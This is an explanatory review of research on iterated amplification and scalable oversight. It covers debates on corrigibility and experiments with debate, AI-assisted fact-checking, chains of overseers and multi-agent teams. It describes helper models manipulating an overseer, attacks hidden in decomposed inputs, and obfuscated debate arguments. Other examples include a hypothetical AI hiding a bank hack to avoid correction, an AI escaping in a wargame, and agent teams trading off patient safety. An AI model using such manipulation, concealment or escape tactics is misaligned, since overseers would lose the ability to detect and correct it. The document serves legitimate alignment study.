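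Christiano replied that by "aligned" he meant trying to do what people want on every input, including strange ones. An agent that gives its successor a reward function that clearly conflicts with human interests is therefore already misaligned. An aligned agent might still fail through incompetence, for example because it doesn't know how to tell its successor to leave people in control, but he wanted to address such failures one by one.

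By September 2018, the two had arrived at a more exact definition of an aligned agent. Such an agent takes no unaligned actions, and it assesses its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to do the same for the next agent. Armstrong accepted that this property passes from round to round, but he now doubted whether H could make sure that A[0] had it to begin with. People have some experience judging whether an assistant is decent, but very little judging how well that assistant would vet a much more powerful one, which will vet others in turn.

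Armstrong's other objection is that the helpers could steer H's decisions in later rounds. H can't take in all the evidence on a question like how to end death, so the helpers have to summarize it and predict what each policy would do. Armstrong compares H to a king with all-seeing ministers. The helpers can lead H to any decision through their choice of words, and they don't need to lie or conspire, because a bias shared by all the copies is enough. Human preferences are also incomplete and partly contradictory, so perhaps any summary would change them.

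Armstrong describes how models could become good at manipulating H without anyone intending it. Suppose H sets several copies to work on a plan and stops them all as soon as one produces something H likes. Distillation then favours whatever produces plans H likes most quickly. Armstrong expects that within a few more rounds the models will be very good at manipulating H, who will have only corrupted tools for detecting it. Christiano had said that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, and Armstrong identifies one that arises from an innocent habit of H's. He thinks this problem would be easy to patch, but he worries about relying on patches, since nobody would know when they had found every flaw.

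Wei Dai answered that Armstrong had overlooked corrigibility, which each round is supposed to pass on instead of a complete set of values. Corrigibility seems to tolerate larger errors in learning than values do, but Wei Dai warned that this advantage "may well be a mirage". The scheme also requires an H who wants to be corrigible, which rules out, for example, a religious fanatic.

Armstrong was not persuaded, and argued in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that strong corrigibility requires working out human values first, except in a few simple cases, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. Christiano, commenting on Armstrong's post, agreed that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely or found a training method that would ensure it. The discussion also raised the case of an honest AI that gives slightly too much weight to certain kinds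 of moral argument and tries to present every argument as clearly as it can. A user could question it at length, get only honest answers and still end up convinced of something wrong. Corrigibility is a reasonable answer to deliberate manipulation, but it does much less to correct a bias that neither the helpers nor H can see.

### What small pieces leave out

Voting among copies can't help if the same input makes all of them fail. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano calls such an input an attack. If a clever argument would persuade one copy of him to sabotage the project, it would persuade ten copies. He proposed to split tasks so finely that no copy sees enough at once to be vulnerable. Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that this limits the overseer. An overseer that sees only tiny inputs can do no more than a lookup table,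 a list with a prepared answer for each input. It therefore can't do any task that a large arrangement of lookup tables can't do.

Wei Dai's prize-winning objection is that alignment is among the things lost when each helper sees only a small piece of a task. A skilled translator's knowledge is stored in the connections of the brain, and the translator can use it only when given whole sentences in context. If each helper sees just a word or two, much of that knowledge is lost. Wei Dai thinks the same is true of being helpful, which depends on a sense of what people usually mean, what they would object to and how to balance one concern against another. People can't put most of this into words. An overseer without it would take requests too literally and not notice that they were ambiguous. The system could try to relearn these things from people outside it, but large questions might corrupt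 those people, and small ones wouldn't draw out what they know.

Wei Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make money. The AI hacks into the user's bank undetected because it doesn't know the user would find this wrong. Christiano classed this as a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack to avoid being corrected, and he thought a system could avoid such deliberate acts without understanding people very well. Wei Dai said he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano called the objection a reasonable response to what he had published.

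Christiano hoped that the lost competence would return. He would start with a small core of reasoning that does nothing incorrigible as it is amplified and gets better at modelling users and spotting ambiguity. For translation, helpers could ask what a phrase might mean, whether it is an idiom and how its meaning depends on its parts. Wei Dai pointed out that the model would then have to learn linguistics, which may be harder for a neural network than learning to translate. And if customers send back bad translations, ordinary training adjusts the whole network, but with amplification it isn't clear which question in an enormous tree needs fixing. Christiano agreed that the subtasks must not be much harder to learn than the task itself. Where only trial and error works, he was prepared to use rules of thumb that nobody understands, if somebody could make a case that they were safe.

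Christiano also conceded that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned". In one of his examples, a helper is asked which behaviour is best according to the values V. The best plan for V may include preventing the user from interfering, so the helper may recommend this simply by answering the question. If the helper is instead asked what to do given that V is the best guess about the user's values, it has reason to check the guess and leave the user in control. Alignment can therefore depend on how a subquestion is worded, and choosing the wording takes the kind of judgment that Wei Dai expects to be lost when tasks are split finely.

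Splitting tasks finely may not provide security either. Langlois won his prize for arguing that a useful system of many small helpers passing messages could probably run any program. An attacker could then hide a program in the input, and the helpers would carry it out step by step without any of them seeing anything suspicious, much as the good people operating Yudkowsky's computer could run a program supplied by an enemy. Hackers already take over software in a similar way, by controlling the order in which pieces of its own code run. Saunders added that limiting what each helper sees may make such attacks harder to detect.

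Christiano's reply answers the objection that a literal-minded overseer would turn against its user. But a well-meaning system can still do great damage, and it can correct flaws in its own corrigibility only if it is competent enough to understand what that would involve. Christiano treated reaching that level of competence as a separate step in his plan, and said that Wei Dai's concerns probably applied most to that step.

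### Where the two sides part

Later in 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long exchange with Christiano to try to identify where they disagreed. He doubted that recursion can do what IDA requires. He compared it to trying to make an aeroplane by building birds, joining them into platforms and joining the platforms into bigger ones, which he said wouldn't fly unless the builder understood aerodynamics. He also argued that inspecting each step of the reasoning wouldn't be enough, because much of what makes people intelligent is never put into words. Someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it, for example, lacks part of general intelligence. Christiano agreed that any safe method of amplification could also serve, very inefficiently, as a safe AI by itself, and called this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard.

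Yudkowsky illustrated his objection about corrigibility with a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime and is otherwise normal. He thought such a mind could exist, but that training on human-labelled examples would be very unlikely to produce it, because nearly everything else the system learned would push against the belief. He considers deference to humans similarly unnatural for a powerful mind. Christiano answered that he wasn't counting on a model that is corrigible in familiar situations to remain so in new ones. He wanted to train for corrigibility on all inputs, and his question was how much bigger the model would have to be. The issue has persisted beyond the debate over IDA. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a later post about MIRI's confidence that alignment is difficult, says its author had not seen anyone really respond to the institute's arguments.

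Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the consequences of imperfect training. Yudkowsky expects a network trained to do X to do mostly X, but with "weird squiggles" on unusual inputs. He expects a powerful optimizer to find these squiggles, and he doesn't expect more computing power to remove them. Christiano said he didn't need the network to match X that closely. He wanted a model that stays well clear of irreversible disasters, and he thought further training could deal with its ordinary mistakes. One commenter objected that avoiding disaster can't be separated from the rest of a job like preventing nuclear war, because many small errors of the same kind can add up to a disaster.

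Christiano hoped that alignment would be like a cryptography library, which takes effort to get working but then needs only longer keys as computers get faster. He put the chance of this at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was over 90% confident that alignment isn't like this. He guessed that about half of their disagreement was about amplification, and the other half was about whether gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can ever produce a model with guaranteed behaviour in the worst case.

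## What experiments show about overseers helped by AI

Christiano hoped that experiments would settle much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. The earliest ones tested whether a model could learn hard tasks from an overseer built from copies of that model, without anyone supplying the right answers.

### The training loop on puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification in 2018 on five kinds of puzzle with exact answers. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and must find where an item ends up after up to 64 shuffles. In another, it must find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. The other three involve tracing a variable through 64 assignments, summing a function over every input that fits a pattern, and finding the root of a tree.

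The shuffling puzzle shows how the overseer can teach the model something it can't yet do. Suppose the model is reliable for up to 32 shuffles. The overseer asks it where an item goes after 32 shuffles, then where an item in that position goes after 32 more. The second reply is the answer for 64 shuffles, and the model is trained to give that answer to a single question about all 64.

For comparison, the team also trained models by supervised learning on the correct answers. IDA solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

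Training can therefore succeed without the kind of outside check that Go provides, at least when every decomposition is sound. In these experiments every decomposition was sound because a hand-written algorithm replaced H. The team acknowledged that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The puzzles also couldn't test alignment, because computing distances gives a model no opportunity to manipulate anyone.

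### Taking real tasks apart

The main experiments on whether people can split up tasks date from 2019 to 2021. *What we do and why* (2019) is a progress report from Ought, a non-profit research organization that Christiano helped fund. Ought first asked participants to complete tasks by splitting them and passing the pieces to others, but any task complex enough to be interesting needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. In March 2019, Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers, which is often easier than producing them.

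In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one. Neither could falsify a quotation. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question went to a new judge, who had to choose between the experts' replies in the same way. One tree of questions ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, without producing an answer to the original question. The organization had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but even its own staff found them hard to devise. It concluded that it had not yet shown the method to be reliable.

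Ought (2020) then ran a simpler experiment. An expert made a claim, either very likely true or very likely false, about a Roger Ebert film review and supported it with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each participant saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If any step was weak, the whole argument failed.

The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Participants who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But the researchers chose the cut-off and the way of combining estimates after seeing the data, and three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%.

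Some of the failures resemble Wei Dai's prediction that small pieces would leave out some knowledge. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which the critic meant as an insult to immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were adults, for example because one character is a college graduate, but no short quotation made this clear.

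Evans, one of the researchers, noted that these experiments involved no machine learning. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied decomposition to GPT-3, a large language model, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an OpenAI project that Christiano helped manage. A fixed procedure cut novels into short passages. People wrote summaries of some passages and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model learned from both. It then summarized groups of its own summaries, people judged the results, and the process repeated until a summary covered the whole book. The people giving feedback didn't have to read the book, which would have made each piece of feedback more than 50 times as expensive.

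The model produced plausible summaries of books with hundreds of thousands of words, but only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people. Many left out important details or missed the broader context. The best summary of Barack Obama's memoir by a version trained only to imitate has two sentences about a woman named Laura with breast cancer and none about his election. But extra training for the helpers at the lowest level did improve the summaries one level up.

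Of the early experiments, this one is the closest to IDA with real people, but a fixed procedure did all the splitting, so nobody had to work out which questions to ask. Models can now process a whole novel at once and no longer need decomposition to summarize it, but a person who hasn't read the novel still needs some way to check the summary.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Splitting an argument into smaller steps may not be enough to make it checkable. In debate, a method related to IDA, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people played all the roles. A dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a flaw neither debater can locate. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100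 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, the large number in Hubinger's example. An honest debater shows that it has prime factors by running a standard test and proving that the test works. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these two claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one was false could also factor the number. The honest debater can reply only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

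A judge could probably learn to distrust that trick. The physics questions in the tests were more worrying, because the researchers could construct dishonest arguments for all of them that looked just like honest ones. Honest arguments also became long and fragile, since experts often know an answer by instinct and need many steps to justify it to a layperson.

In IDA, the same problem arises when H splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. The result may look as well supported as a good answer unless someone works through the entire tree of subquestions. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that both methods could verify conclusions whose full justification is far too large to write out. They came to think that the arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in training. They also came to think that many important decisions have no justification that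 small, which is a serious difficulty for informed oversight.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a newer form of debate designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler method that covers the same problems. Both are partial remedies because they work only for problems that have sufficiently stable decompositions, which roughly means that small errors in the subanswers don't overturn the main answer. The guarantees are mathematical and don't show how many real tasks meet this condition.

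### People judging with an AI's help

Help from an AI can make a person's judgment worse, even on a task small enough for one person. Jain and colleagues recount that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2024 to find mistakes in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

In October 2025, Jain and colleagues reported a study of fact-checking that used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given to users, each with a reference label from high-quality raters. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. The participants came from an online recruitment service and had no special training in fact-checking.

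In the first wave, 475 people worked without help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, majority votes were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

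Ten separate groups then rated sentences the AI was unsure about. One group worked unaided and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 hardest sentences, the only help that significantly improved accuracy was search results with quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. It raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Other kinds of assistance helped when the AI was right but could do harm when it was wrong, as these examples show.

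| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better: 79.3%, against 71.3% unaided | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better: 86% | Worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

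Raters relied too much on the AI even though the interface warned them in several places that its output could be misleading. Showing two opposing cases side by side removed both the harm and the benefit, perhaps because people ignored both cases. Nobody had trained the fact-checker to persuade, but it misled people by giving reasons for a wrong verdict, which is a mild form of what Armstrong feared from the king's ministers.

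The combined system reached 91.3% when raters were given only evidence and their majority vote was again used. Practice may explain part of the gain, since people from the earlier waves could take part again. In a later wave, the combined system reached 90.3% using votes from practised raters who had no help. Individual accuracy without help had by then risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

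Christiano's argument that overseers keep improving assumes that better helpers never make an overseer worse. In this study, a helper that was more accurate than most of the raters could still make their judgments worse, depending on what the raters saw and how much practice they had. The researchers did not train a new model on the combined judgments, so the study covers only a single amplification step.

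Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern across more tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, but they made different mistakes. Choosing the right answer whenever either the group or Claude gave it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

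Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. One showed people up to three candidate answers with reasons. In the other, a model split the task, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But on the questions the model got wrong, where an overseer is most needed, people's accuracy fell from about 36% to 21% or 22%. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind of help and 84.9% with the second. The researchers caution that they compared conditions without establishing cause, so other differences may account for part of the drop.

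They also tried using confidence scores to choose between the two sources' answers. Across 260 combinations of dataset, model and scoring method, even the best rule in each case did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than simply using the better source. Jain and colleagues had made this approach work for fact-checking, but it doesn't seem to carry over easily.

### Chains of overseers

IDA needs oversight to work round after round. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a chain of overseers would work, using four games between language models. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the correct side. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a fault the opponent has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

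The researchers gave each model a rating for general ability and separate ratings for how well it plays each side of a game. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

An overseer whose rating in the game is 400 points below its opponent's therefore wins one time in eleven.

They then calculated the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap in ability at each one but creates more chances to fail. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and skill on both sides rises point for point with general ability. Against an opponent with 400 points more general ability, a single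 step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Ten steps of 40 points succeed 89% of the time each, but only 31% together.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps for each game, oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Success rates fall further as the gap grows.

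These figures aren't estimates for IDA, because the overseers were weaker models working without a human or many helpers, and the researchers calculated the chains from fitted lines rather than running them. They also treated the links as independent and told the opponents to behave badly. But the calculation shows how quickly a chain weakens when no link is very reliable, which is the problem Christiano's reliability amplification was meant to solve. It also suggests which kinds of oversight are worth building. In Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better while stronger opponents gained little, but in Backdoor Code, added ability helped the opponent more.

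### Teams of aligned agents

Amplification also requires that many copies of an aligned model form an aligned system when they work together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The models had already gone through Anthropic's ordinary alignment training. The researchers did not train the teams by IDA, since no human took part in the teams and no new model learned from their output.

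In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the 100-patient test, which would cost an average of $1,445 even if nobody else was treated. Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Neither a model's general ability nor its behaviour on one task reliably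 predicted how a team would behave on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part, so teams tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. In the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across models, but it shrank to four when the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The explanation fit the news task less well.

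Having agents review each other's work, letting them talk in a group chat, or telling programmers to report concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole, with the power to change any part. Christiano had conceded that an organization of aligned agents can be unaligned, and these teams show how that can happen without any agent pursuing a harmful aim. In IDA, H would naturally take responsibility for the whole. But a manager who waited for reports was not enough, so H would need some way to test the combined result.

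### Present use and the open question of decomposition

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is "no documented case" of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. They use the term for structured methods of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, including IDA and debate. Companies may use such methods without disclosing it.

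Overseers also commonly use AI help in less formal ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. Anthropic's safeguards include automatic reviews. One OpenAI researcher wrote that staff had no real choice but to have another copy of a model read the first copy's output. This looks something like an amplified overseer, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme under which development continues only if the people responsible show that they understand the work.

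How much work people can usefully split up is still unknown. Wu and colleagues called this an open question in 2021, and Shi and colleagues still leave open which tasks can be usefully split. Shi and colleagues' own test of splitting tasks provided little evidence on this. On questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers and seldom had to add anything missing.
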